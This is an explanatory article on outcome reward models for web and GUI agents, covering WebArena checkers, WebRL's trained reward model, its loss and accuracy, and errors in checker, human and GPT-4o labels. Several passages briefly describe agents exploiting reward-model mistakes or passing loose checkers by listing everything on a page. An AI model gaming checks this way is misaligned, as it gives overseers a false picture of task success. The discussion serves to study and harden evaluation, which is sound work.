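# Outcome reward models for web and GUI agents trained in interactive benchmark environments

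## What is an outcome reward model, and why do web and GUI agents need one?

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a machine-learning model that takes the record of a finished task attempt and labels the attempt a success or a failure. Researchers use ORMs to train web agents and graphical user interface (GUI) agents. A web agent follows a user's instruction, given in ordinary language, by reading a web page and choosing what to click or type next. A GUI agent does the same with phone apps and desktop programs. Both usually run on a large language model or a vision-language model, which takes in screenshots as well as text.

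Web and GUI agents can improve by trial and error if something separates their good attempts from their bad ones. Researchers have written small programs to do this for benchmark tasks. Most tasks that people might want done on a computer have no such program, but an outcome reward model (ORM) can take its place.

### One task, from instruction to reward

Much of the work on web agents uses WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test bed with working copies of an online shop, a Reddit-style forum, the code-hosting site GitLab and a shop's administration pages, plus a map and an offline Wikipedia. The copied sites contain data from their real counterparts, and the test bed includes 812 tasks. Researchers run everything on their own machines, so they can return a site to its initial state within about a minute by restarting it.

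One task is to post a question on the forum asking whether the user needs a car in New York. At each step the agent receives the current page's address, a list of open tabs and the page's content. The content can be HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, which is a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. The elements are numbered, and the agent replies with a single action, such as `click [1582]` to press the button with that number. It can also type text, scroll, switch tabs or go to an address. A competent agent would open the forum's New York section, find the form for a new post, type the question and submit it. Once on the new post's page, it would issue `stop` to end the attempt.

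The agent is the model that chooses the actions, and reinforcement-learning papers often call it the policy. A trajectory, or rollout, is the record of an attempt, including the instruction, the pages or screenshots, the actions, and the final answer if the task required one.

To turn this trajectory into a reward, Zhou and colleagues used a checker, a program written by hand to test whether this particular task was completed. The checker finds the address of the newest post, opens that page and extracts the post's text with a line of JavaScript. The reward is 1 if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC", and 0 otherwise. An agent that wrote a good post in the wrong section gets 0, the same as one that never left the home page.

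Other tasks need different comparisons. If the task is to show the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user, the checker compares the final address with the correct one. If the task is to name the customer with the most cancellations, it compares the agent's answer with the string "Samantha Jones". Some answers can take too many forms for string matching, such as a walking time written as "2h58min" or "2:58". For those, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether the answer means the same as the reference, and its decision matched their own in 39 of 40 cases they checked by hand. Some checkers therefore already use a language model, but they use it for a much easier judgment than an ORM makes, because a person has supplied the right answer.

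These checks work for only one task. If the instruction were changed to ask about a car in Boston, the forum checker would reject every correct post. Someone then has to write new conditions, which takes skill. Three of the WebArena researchers, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs for tasks that navigate or change a site. For questions with a textual answer, two annotators worked out each answer separately, and a third settled disagreements. The team saved work by writing 241 templates with blanks, which they filled in an average of 3.3 ways each.

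### VisualAgentBench and WebArena-Lite

WebArena included test tasks but no training tasks. *VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides both for five environments, with 746 test tasks and 4,482 training trajectories in total. Only two of the five, the Android phone and the WebArena sites, involve ordinary GUI work, but in all five, an agent acts in a live environment and a judging function inspects the result.

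| Environment | What the agent does | What counts as success | Test tasks | Training trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGibson | Moves objects around a simulated house | Every goal condition holds within 100 turns | 181 | 872 |
| Minecraft | Obtains a given item in the game | The item is in the inventory within 100 rounds | 116 | 382 |
| AndroidLab | Operates phone apps | The device and screen reach the required state, or the answer matches | 119 | 1,213 |
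| WebArena-Lite | Operates the WebArena sites | The task's WebArena-style checker passes | 165 | 1,186 |
| CSS | Repairs the styling of a web page | The rendered page matches a target design | 165 | 829 |

WebArena-Lite is the part that matters most for reward models. Its 165 test tasks come from the original 812 and exclude those that span several sites. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Visual Agent Bench*, the preprint of the same work, that they corrected faulty answers or matching rules in some of these tasks, though the appendix gives the number as 30 in one place and 39 in another.

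The 1,186 training instances came from about 40 prototypes, which are tasks with placeholders, such as "find the price of [product]". Five of the researchers wrote the prototypes, and for each they also wrote a script that solves it by driving the browser automatically. They then filled the placeholders with items from the site, including some invalid ones, and had a language model rephrase the resulting instructions for variety. Once a placeholder is filled with a particular fax machine, the site has one correct price, and a reward function can compare the agent's answer with it. Running the script on the filled-in task produces a correct trajectory, so each finished instance has an instruction, a trajectory and a reward function.

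Each prototype yields roughly 30 instances, so the same human effort produces about nine times as many instances as it did with WebArena's templates. There are still only 40 kinds of task, however, and Liu and colleagues note that a scripted solver can handle only the prototypes it was written for.

### The definition

Write $I$ for the instruction and $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$ for the trajectory, where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it took, the last of which may carry an answer. An outcome reward model is a function

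$$\hat{R}(I, \tau) \in \{0, 1\},$$

with 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Many ORMs compute a probability internally and then cut it off at a threshold; the one that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained on WebArena-Lite outputs 1 when it gives "YES" a higher probability than "NO". If the developers fitted the model's weights on labelled trajectories, it is a trained reward model. If they simply asked a general-purpose model for a verdict, it is a prompted judge. The function is the same in both cases.

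A checker also outputs a 0 or a 1, but it has more information than an ORM. Zhou and colleagues define their reward as a function $r(a_1, \dots, a_T, s_1, \dots, s_T)$ of the actions and the *states* of the site, where a state includes the database behind the pages. An ORM normally gets just the observations, which reflect the true state only in part (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025, *Web-Shepherd*). A page may display "saved" when the database holds the wrong value. The checker also contains a reference answer. Without one, an ORM that reads a trajectory ending in "Samantha Jones" has to establish from the recorded pages that she has the most cancellations. If the agent never opened the right report, those pages may not contain the evidence. However, one ORM can judge attempts at any instruction, while each checker works for only one.

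### What reinforcement learning does with the reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights so that it collects more reward. The agent attempts a task, usually several times and with some randomness in its choices. The training algorithm then makes the actions from rewarded attempts more probable and, in most variants, makes the actions from failed attempts less so. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey, write the quantity to maximise as

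$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards under the policy $\pi$ over at most $H$ steps, with a factor $\gamma$ that discounts later rewards. When the only reward is a 1 or a 0 at the end, and $\gamma$ is 1, the sum collapses to the probability that the agent succeeds. Put an ORM in the checker's place and training raises something slightly different, the probability that the ORM outputs 1. The simplest version of the procedure is filtered behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to imitate only those of its own trajectories that earned a 1. With this method *WebGym* (2026) reports raising an eight-billion-parameter vision-language model from 26.2% to 42.9% success on its test tasks. Nobody has to show the agent how to do a task for this to work. It is enough to recognise a finished one.

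### Critics and process reward models

Two other kinds of model also produce scores during agent training, and papers sometimes use "value", "reward" and "verifier" so loosely that readers can't tell which kind is meant.

A critic estimates, partway through a task, the chance that the agent will eventually succeed. Qi and colleagues train theirs on finished attempts by minimising

$$-\big[\, r \log V + (1 - r) \log (1 - V) \,\big],$$

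where $r$ is the final reward of the attempt and $V$ is the critic's estimate at an earlier step. The loss is small when the critic gave high values along the way to attempts that succeeded and low values to attempts that failed. Subtracting one estimate from the next shows whether an action improved the agent's prospects, which helps the algorithm decide which actions to encourage. A critic's score belongs to a particular agent, since a page from which a strong agent nearly always succeeds may be hopeless for a weak one. An ORM's verdict should not depend on who made the attempt. The critic also learns from final rewards, so where those come from an ORM, it inherits the ORM's mistakes.

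A process reward model scores single steps. *WebOperator* (2025) defines one as a function that scores a candidate action before the agent executes it. The function takes the instruction and the history up to that action and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how productive the action is likely to be. WebOperator follows a design by Kim and colleagues, whose model writes a checklist of subgoals from the instruction and scores an action by the progress it makes on the list.

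Kim and colleagues make two arguments for scoring steps instead of outcomes. The first is that a single 0 at the end of a twenty-step attempt doesn't show that the first nineteen steps were fine and only the last was wrong. This is a real weakness of outcome rewards, and critic models exist largely to reduce it. The second is that an ORM is useless while an agent is working for a real user, because the agent cannot book eight plane tickets and let the ORM pick the best booking. This is true of purchases, but the argument applies less widely than they think. Many WebArena tasks only look something up, as Zhou and colleagues observe, and an agent can safely repeat those. Even purchases are harmless during training on sites that researchers can reset.

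Step scores have their own drawback, because someone must define a good step. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of 40,000 step-level comparisons from human demonstrations, treating the expert's action as right and alternatives proposed by models as wrong. Some of those alternatives were equally valid routes to the goal, so the team had to add rules to filter them out. It is easier to check whether the post about cars ended up on the forum than to judge whether the fourth click was wise. The two approaches can be used together, and *OpAgent* (2026) combines a judge of the whole trajectory with a rule-based score for each step. But step scores cannot replace the outcome, because an agent can take a series of sensible steps and stop one click short of the goal.

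### Counting the errors

An ORM can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a failed trajectory that it labels a success, and a false negative is a successful trajectory that it labels a failure. Suppose an agent makes 400 attempts, of which 100 really succeed, and an ORM labels them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | ORM outputs 1 | ORM outputs 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
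| Task not completed | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 110 | 290 | 400 |

Precision is the share of trajectories labelled as successes that are real successes, here 80 of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of real successes that the ORM labels as successes, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of failures that the ORM labels as successes, 30 of 300, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, 350 of 400, or 87.5%.

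These measures can differ widely, and how much depends on how often the agent succeeds. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, raising its success rate on the WebArena-Lite test tasks from 4.8% to 42.4%. If the same imaginary ORM, with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, judges 400 attempts by an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, it recognises 16 of the 20 successes but also passes 38 of the 380 failures. Its precision is then only 30%, so most of the attempts the agent would learn to imitate are failures. For an agent that succeeds 42.5% of the time, the same ORM reaches a precision of 86%. Accuracy does not reveal this difference. With the weak agent, a model that output 0 every time would be 95% accurate and would teach the agent nothing. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of real successes in the test data.

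### More tasks than checkers

An agent in training gets through tasks much faster than people can write checkers for them. Qi and colleagues ran eight rounds of training, and in each round GPT-4o proposed new tasks modelled on the ones the agent had just failed. They kept 500 per round, for a total of 4,000 tasks, nearly five times as many as in WebArena. None of these tasks had a checker, which they give as their reason for training an ORM. On a larger scale, *Weblica* (2026) used a prompted judge to select the successful attempts from a larger pool, which left 51,700 trajectories for imitation.

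Some tasks can't be checked by a program, however much time people have to write one. *Weblica* notes that many web tasks are too open-ended to judge with a program or a string comparison. It also uses GPT-4o as the judge during reinforcement learning, and reports that the model agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues built WebArena on their own copies of websites because live sites change without notice and block automated visitors. Hosting the copies also lets a checker query the database directly. But according to ServiceNow, which maintains a revised edition called WebArena-Verified, the original checks break when the interface changes. Newer projects such as *OpenWebRL* (2026) train their agents on the open web, where researchers cannot query the database or reset the site, and a reference answer may be out of date by the following week. The reward then has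 to come from a model that evaluates the agent's trajectory.

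## How is an outcome reward model trained from trajectories?

Developers train an outcome reward model by supervised learning. They collect finished attempts at tasks that have checkers, use each checker's verdict as the label, and fit a language model to predict the label from the record of the attempt. Then they apply the model to tasks that have no checker. This works only if the same features distinguish success from failure in both groups of tasks.

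Qi and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI used this approach in WebRL. They describe the data, the input, the settings and a test of the trained model, which they also released, so a reader can follow most of the steps.

### From 1,186 tasks to 12,200 samples

Qi and colleagues started with the WebArena-Lite training set, which has 1,186 instructions, each paired with a correct trajectory and a checker. They enlarged it by rewording the instructions and by swapping details such as place and product names. Swapping details, unlike rewording, changes the correct answer, so they adjusted the checkers to match.

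Training the reward model also required failed trajectories. The original trajectories come from scripts that solve the task, so a model trained only on them could get a perfect training score by approving everything. The team ran several agents on the enlarged task set and labelled the attempts with the checkers. WebRL reports in one passage that these rollouts came from its own agent and some of the comparison agents, and in another that they came from all the comparison agents. The comparison agents included open models trained by imitation, filtered behaviour cloning and two other reinforcement-learning methods.

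Training the reward model on trajectories from several agents helps because agents fail in different ways, and one agent's failures would include few examples of the other kinds. Qi and colleagues found that agents trained by imitation often got stuck scrolling down when a task required them to read a table. Other attempts ended on the wrong page.

Together with the original samples, the rollouts brought the total to 12,200 labelled trajectories. If all 1,186 originals are in that total, about 11,000 are rollouts, or roughly nine for each original task. Qi and colleagues do not say how many of the 12,200 are successes, though the originals alone would make up nearly 10%. The checkers did all the labelling, so nobody had to read the trajectories. (Other projects get their labels from people or from stronger models.)

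### The instruction, the actions and the last page

WebRL's reward model does not receive the whole trajectory. In the notation of the previous section, its input is

$$x = (I, a_1, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

which is the instruction, all the actions, and the HTML of the final page only.

One of WebRL's tasks is to list the canceled orders of a customer named Jennifer White by decreasing total value. The agent clicks "Sales" in the menu of the shop's administration site, then "Orders", then a "Clear all" button, before taking further actions. When it stops, the reward model receives the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the final page, which the prompt labels "The Current Screenshot" although the model receives no image. The model must then answer YES or NO to whether the agent succeeded.

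Qi and colleagues dropped the earlier pages because HTML documents are long, even after simplification, and they trained the reward model on inputs of at most 16,384 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Correct solutions in WebArena take about ten steps on average, so including ten pages would have left about 1,600 tokens for each. Qi and colleagues were following Jiayi Pan and colleagues, who used a similar shortcut in their 2024 work on evaluating agents automatically.

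The last page and the list of actions are enough to reveal many failures. The HTML shows when the agent stopped on the wrong page, and the list shows the same action many times when the agent got stuck in a loop. For the Jennifer White task, the right final page would show the orders with their status, recipient and total value.

The action list also includes comments and notes written by the agent. `Click [4]` is meaningless without the page where element 4 appears, so WebRL's agents add a comment to each action that describes the element, such as "the 'Orders' link". They can also write notes that quote information from the current page, which matter when the evidence is spread over several pages. For example, one instruction that GPT-4o generated during WebRL's training is to compare the largest pending order with the largest completed order in a given period. An agent that filters the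 orders by one status and then by the other finishes on a page with half of the evidence. The reward model receives the other half only if the agent wrote it down, and it has no page to check that number against if the agent copied it wrong.

### YES, NO and the loss

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and choosing the next one accordingly. Qi and colleagues left this mechanism as it was. Once the model has processed the prompt, they compare the probabilities of two possible replies:

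$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(\text{YES} \mid x) > p(\text{NO} \mid x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward model keeps the language model's output layer, so it can use what it learned about the words "yes" and "no" in earlier training. The alternative is to add a new output layer that produces a single number, like the one in WebRL's critic, which starts from random values.

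The approach comes from *Generative Verifiers*, a 2024 paper by Lunjun Zhang and colleagues, to which Qi and colleagues refer without writing out a loss of their own. For a one-word reply, the standard next-token loss is

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, r_i \log p_\phi(\text{YES} \mid x_i) + (1 - r_i) \log p_\phi(\text{NO} \mid x_i) \,\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $N$ is the number of trajectories and $r_i$ is the checker's label. For each trajectory one of the two terms vanishes, which leaves the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The formula looks much like the critic's loss, but the critic learns from every step of an attempt, while the reward model gets one example per finished attempt.

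Suppose that the agent has listed Jennifer White's orders correctly, so $r = 1$, and that the model gives YES a probability of 0.30, NO 0.60 and all other tokens together 0.10 (the numbers are invented). NO is more probable than YES, so the predicted reward is 0, a false negative. The loss is $-\ln 0.30 = 1.20$. To reduce it, the training algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to each token's raw score, which the model converts into a probability. For the correct token, the slope is its probability minus 1, here −0.70. For any other token, the slope is its probability, so 0.60 for NO. The algorithm changes each score in the direction that lowers the loss, raising the score of YES and lowering that of NO.

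If the model later assigns the same input a probability of 0.75 for YES and 0.24 for NO, the loss falls to 0.29 and the reward is 1. If the checker had labelled this attempt a failure, the same probabilities would give a loss of $-\ln 0.24 = 1.43$. A more confident mistake, with a probability of only 0.02 for NO, would give a loss of 3.91.

It is also worth working out what the loss does with attempts that look alike but ended differently. Take a group of training inputs that the model cannot tell apart, of which a share $q$ were successes. If the model gives YES a probability $p$ and NO the rest, its average loss on the group is

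$$-\big[\, q \log p + (1 - q) \log (1 - p) \,\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $q/p = (1-q)/(1-p)$, so $p = q$. A well-fitted model therefore outputs the success rate of similar attempts in its training data, and it judges them all by whether most of them succeeded. If only 30% succeeded, it rejects them all, including the successful ones. Dropping the earlier pages makes these groups larger, because attempts with the same actions and last page then look identical to the model even if their earlier pages differed. The model's judgments also depend on which agents supplied the training data, since a stronger agent's attempts that end on the same page may succeed more often than not.

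Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO sets the threshold at even odds. A developer more concerned about false positives could require YES to be, for example, four times as probable as NO, and accept more false negatives. Qi and colleagues report results only for even odds.

### A short training run

The released reward model, THUDM's *webrl-orm-llama-3.1-8b*, is a Llama model with 8.03 billion parameters (THUDM is the Tsinghua group's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face). It is about the same size as the smaller of the two Llama agents that WebRL trained. Qi and colleagues list these settings for the reward model and for the agent's initial training by imitation:

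| Setting | Reward model | Agent, imitation stage |
|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data (epochs) | 4 | 1 |
| Examples per update (batch size) | 128 | 128 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| Longest input | 16,384 tokens | 16,384 tokens |

With 12,200 samples, four passes and 128 samples per update, the number of updates is

$$\frac{12{,}200 \times 4}{128} \approx 381.$$

During the first tenth of these, about 38 updates, the learning rate climbs to its peak, and afterwards it declines along a cosine curve.

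The 380 updates are a small amount of training for a language model of this size. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists training an outcome reward model among the complications that make web-agent training hard to use in practice. This objection is fair if it refers to the preparation rather than the updates. The preparation involves writing the original checkers, adapting them to the altered tasks and running agents through about 11,000 attempts on working websites. None of this is necessary if every training task already has a checker, but WebRL's generated tasks had none.

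### About 80% accuracy

Qi and colleagues tested the reward model on two sets of trajectories. The first contains attempts at the WebArena-Lite test tasks, with the checkers' verdicts as ground truth. The second contains 100 sampled rollouts that they labelled by hand. They do not say which tasks these rollouts came from, but tasks with checkers would not have needed hand labels. If the rollouts came from the generated tasks, the second set better matches how the reward model is used.

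Three prompted judges evaluated the same sets. The first, GPT-4-Turbo, received the same text as the reward model. The second had two stages: a captioning model described the screenshot in words, then GPT-4-Turbo gave the verdict. The third, GPT-4V, is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and it worked directly from the screenshot.

| Judge | Accuracy on WebArena-Lite test tasks | Accuracy on hand-labelled rollouts |
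|---|---|---|
| WebRL's reward model | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, same input | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| Captioner and GPT-4-Turbo | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is the best controlled because both judges had the same input, so the gap of eight or nine points must come from the models and their training. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on these websites outperformed a leading general model of the time that had not been trained on them. This comparison does not cover more recent judges, but later tests do.

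Both test sets are small. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent trajectories is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 80.8% on 165 test tasks has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 87%. An accuracy of 79.4% on 100 rollouts has a standard error of 4.0 points and an interval of about 71% to 87%. The model's true accuracy could therefore be several points above or below 80%.

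The reward model's lead over the prompted judges is less certain than it looks in the table. It beat the best of them, the captioner with GPT-4-Turbo, by 8.2 points on the test tasks and 6.1 points on the rollouts. If the two judges' results are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are 4.6 and 6.0 points, so neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. A paired comparison would normally be more precise, because all the judges assessed the same trajectories. But it requires the number of trajectories on which two judges disagreed, and Qi and colleagues do not report that. The reward model scored higher than all three prompted judges on both sets, so it probably was better, but these samples are too small to show precisely by how much.

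The percentages also don't match the sample sizes, since no whole number of correct verdicts out of 165 gives 80.8% (133 gives 80.6% and 134 gives 81.2%), and none out of 100 gives 79.4%. The percentages may be averages over repeated runs, or the samples may have had other sizes. All four test-task figures would fit a sample of 146 trajectories, with 118, 105, 106 and 104 correct verdicts. That sample size would raise the standard error only slightly, to 3.3 points, but would leave the other 19 tasks unaccounted for.

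### The missing split of errors

Qi and colleagues do not report the reward model's false positive or false negative rate, the share of test trajectories that were successes, or which agent produced the attempts at the test tasks. Their eight-billion-parameter Llama agent completed 20.6% of these tasks after imitation training and 42.4% at the end of WebRL. A model that always answered NO would have an accuracy of 79.4% on attempts from the earlier version, nearly the same as the reward model's, but only 57.6% on attempts from the final version.

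An accuracy of 80.8% means that 19.2% of the verdicts are wrong. The precision and recall depend on what kind of errors they are:

| Share of real successes | Only false positives | Equal numbers of both | Only false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.4% | precision 69%, recall 100% | precision 77%, recall 77% | precision 100%, recall 55% |
| 20.6% | precision 52%, recall 100% | precision 53%, recall 53% | precision 100%, recall 7% |

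In the top right corner, the agent would learn only from genuine successes but miss almost half of them. In the bottom left, nearly half of the attempts it was rewarded for would be failures. The published accuracy fits both cases. WebRL's agent later doubled its score on independent checkers, so it must have received a useful signal. This makes the worst combinations unlikely, but the actual rates can't be worked out from this result.

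### Familiar tasks and familiar agents

The test tasks may have resembled the tasks used to train the reward model. The test tasks come from WebArena's 241 templates, and the training tasks come from the 40 or so prototypes that the VisualAgentBench team wrote for the same websites. Both sets could easily include a request for a product's price, for example. Qi and colleagues do not report whether any prototypes match the templates of test tasks. If some do, part of the test measured how well the model recognises success on kinds of task it had already seen in training.

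It would be fairly easy to test whether the reward model is accurate on task templates it was not trained on. The task format that Qi and colleagues published with their code has a field for each task's template number. Someone could group the tasks by template, exclude some groups from the training data and measure accuracy on those. They would also need to compare the tasks' wording, since template numbers may not match between the two task sets. The test would still cover only the same five websites, so it would not measure how the reward model performs on an unfamiliar one.

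The agents were also familiar to the reward model. By one of their two accounts, Qi and colleagues trained it partly on rollouts from the WebRL agent, whose attempts it was meant to judge. This was sensible for use inside WebRL, because the model was trained on the kinds of mistakes it would later encounter. But it makes the accuracy figures a poor guide to how the model would judge a different agent. It also gave the model an advantage over the GPT-4 judges, which had no examples from these agents.

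The reward model may also have gained an advantage by learning the checkers' specific requirements. A checker may accept an answer only in a particular format. A model trained on thousands of its verdicts can learn this, while a prompted judge that accepts a sensible answer in another format is marked wrong. The hand-labelled rollouts are some evidence against this explanation, because people judged those outcomes and the reward model still led by 6 to 9 points. With 100 rollouts, however, a moderate effect of this kind could easily go unnoticed.

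### Did the reward model change as the agent improved?

WebRL trained its agent in eight phases, each with new tasks. Hu and colleagues write in their 2026 survey of reinforcement learning for GUI agents that WebRL trains its reward model on "on-policy" trajectories, which come from the agent currently in training. They say this ties "reward updates" to the agent's changing behaviour, making it harder for the agent to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Their description suggests that the reward model is retrained as the agent improves.

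The description by Qi and colleagues suggests that the reward model is trained once, before the first phase. Their pseudocode lists it as an input, along with the base model and the number of phases. Each phase uses the reward model to label new rollouts and updates the agent and the critic, but no line updates the reward model. They also describe only one set of 12,200 samples and one set of training settings.

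The software released by Qi and colleagues is consistent with this. One command trains the agent and the critic in each phase, and a separate script loads a finished reward model to label trajectories. The Hugging Face history of THUDM's *webrl-orm-llama-3.1-8b* (2024) shows one upload of the model, on 9 December 2024. A team might publish only its last version, so the single upload is weak evidence on its own, but none of the material describes retraining between phases. The survey is probably right that some of the training data came from WebRL's own agent, and wrong if it means that the reward model kept changing during the eight phases.

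There may have been an earlier reward model, however. The comparison agents trained by filtered behaviour cloning and by advantage-weighted regression (a method that imitates better actions more strongly) learned from data that WebRL's agent had collected in its first phase. The agent trained with DigiRL, another reinforcement-learning method, practised on that phase's instructions. GPT-4o had written those instructions and they had no checkers, so some model must already have been judging the attempts. Yet Qi and colleagues say they trained the reward model partly on rollouts from the comparison agents. Most likely, they used a preliminary reward model, or another judge, to train some of these agents and then trained the final version on the rollouts, but they do not describe this step.

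The reward model stayed fixed over the eight phases, while the Llama agent's success rate on the test tasks roughly doubled and its typical mistakes changed. Verdicts based on the success rates in the original 12,200 samples could therefore become too strict for some kinds of attempt and too lenient for others. Qi and colleagues could have retrained the reward model without checkers for the generated tasks. After each phase, they could have run the current agent on the WebArena-Lite training tasks, labelled its attempts with the existing checkers and added them to the reward model's data. They do not report trying this or break down the reward model's accuracy by phase, so it is unclear how much that accuracy changed.

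## What data does it need, and who supplies the labels?

WebRL trained its reward model on labels from checkers. Other developers have had people or a stronger model label trajectories. These sources differ in cost and in the tasks they can cover, and a reward model tends to reproduce the systematic errors of the source of its labels.

### Checkers

Once someone has written a checker for a task, each further label takes only the computing time to run it, so a team can label hundreds of attempts at that task. But the checker works only for that task, and most checkers inspect the site right after the attempt, so they can't label old recordings of trajectories. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's revised edition of WebArena, avoids the second limit by checking a log of the browser's network traffic, which a team can store and re-examine later.

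Checkers can reject successful attempts, although researchers usually treat their verdicts as the truth. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four settings, which differed in the step limit and in whether the agent received written guidance. The checkers accepted 192 of the 660 attempts. Human reviewers examined the 468 rejected attempts and found that 47 had done what the instruction asked. So 10% of the failure labels were wrong, and the checkers missed about a fifth of the 239 successes, assuming that every attempt they accepted was genuine. The reviewers did not examine the accepted attempts, so the audit gives no false positive rate. An agent trained on the scripted WebArena-Lite solutions would probably have fewer successes rejected than GPT-5.5 did, because it has seen the answer format that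 the checkers expect.

Many of these errors come from how the instructions are worded. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reports that some WebArena checkers require an exact match with the reference answer even though the instruction never tells the agent to return only the answer, so a correct answer inside a full sentence fails. Gan and colleagues' reviewers also overturned rejections where the agent had listed the right items in a different order and the instruction had not specified one.

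Looser matching produces the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. Some checkers accept any answer that contains the right string, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent could pass them by listing everything on the page. In one task from the same paper, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and WebArena's language-model comparison accepted it.

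That comparison had looked very reliable in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Of the 82 tasks that use it, 49 have a date or a duration as the answer, and GPT-4 made no mistakes when they gave it such answers in different formats. But they drew the wrong answers at random, and a random date is much easier to reject than a duration that is ten minutes off. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges, while ServiceNow has since replaced the language model with rules that recognise "Jan" and "January" as the same month.

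A checker may also test the wrong thing. In an example from ServiceNow, a task asked for data from a page, but the original checker tested only whether the agent had reached that page, so an agent that opened it and reported nothing passed.

A checker that was correct when written can become wrong when the site changes. *Web$hell* (2026) had to drop questions from WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about existing websites, because their reference pages had gone offline or no longer contained the evidence. Self-hosted copies of sites avoid most of these problems, but changes from an earlier attempt can remain if the reset fails. Gan and colleagues flagged at least one task where this may have happened.

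In other cases the instruction is ambiguous, and the checker accepts only the reading its author had in mind. *WebArena Verified*, the paper on ServiceNow's revised edition of WebArena, audited all 812 tasks. It clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired faulty checks and tested the site's stored data wherever a task was supposed to change it. These changes reduced false negatives by about 11% for the paper's baseline agent.

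Such errors harm a reward model more when they are systematic than when they are random. If checkers wrongly reject a random fifth of good attempts, a well-fitted model gives YES a probability of 0.8 for attempts of that kind and still accepts them all. But if a checker rejects every answer phrased as a sentence, the model learns to reject them too. Most of the errors above are systematic, but these are also easier to fix, since repairing one checker corrects all the labels it produced.

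### Human annotators

People can label any trajectory they can read, including attempts on live websites and at tasks too open-ended for a program to check, but labelling takes a long time. In *OSReward*, Qiushi Sun, Kanzhi Cheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,019 trajectories for a benchmark that tests judges, which took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per trajectory. Three annotators independently reviewed every screenshot, thought and action and wrote down their reasons, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. At that rate, labelling WebRL's 12,200 samples would have taken about 9,600 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

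Using one annotator per trajectory would be much cheaper but would leave more mistakes. In the first pass, pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of the trajectories, and all three agreed on 75%. Reviewers later rechecked 373 difficult trajectories and found 18 whose labels were simply wrong. Most of the difficult trajectories were failures that looked like completed tasks or successes that took a roundabout route.

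Clear tasks and guidelines seem to help annotators agree. *Emergence WebVoyager*, a revision of a live-website benchmark, reports 95.9% agreement between annotators after its developers standardised how to set up tasks and treat failures. The tasks differ from those in OSReward, so the guidelines may explain only part of the gap in agreement.

### GPT-4o as the labeller

A stronger model can label a trajectory in seconds and generate an explanation for the label. The OpenWebRL team distilled its judge from a stronger model, and *SEAgent* (Zeyi Sun, Ziyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the same on a small scale for an agent that operates desktop programs.

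The World State Model is a reward model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model. Its developers ran two agents on 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark with checkers, and saved the screenshots from each attempt. GPT-4o then described each screenshot, reasoned about the attempt, and stated whether it had succeeded and where the first error occurred. The developers kept only the 860 attempts, about 20 per task, for which GPT-4o's judgment of success matched the checker's result. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots taken before and after an action, each with GPT-4o's description of what had changed.

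The success labels in this set are as reliable as OSWorld's checkers. GPT-4o supplied the reasoning and the position of the first error, and no checker tested either. The filter also has a drawback: it removes the attempts that GPT-4o misjudged, which are likely to be the hard ones.

Zeyi Sun and colleagues measured precision on three sets of trajectories. The first was *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of web trajectories for testing judges. The second covered all of OSWorld, and the third covered only its office and professional programs, which supplied no training data.

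| Judge | AgentRewardBench | OSWorld | Office and professional programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, last screenshot | 64.1% | 37.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all screenshots | 25.4% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| World State Model without the 1,000 pairs | 69.1% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| World State Model | 71.6% | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o, all screenshots | 72.1% | 74.6% | 70.4% |

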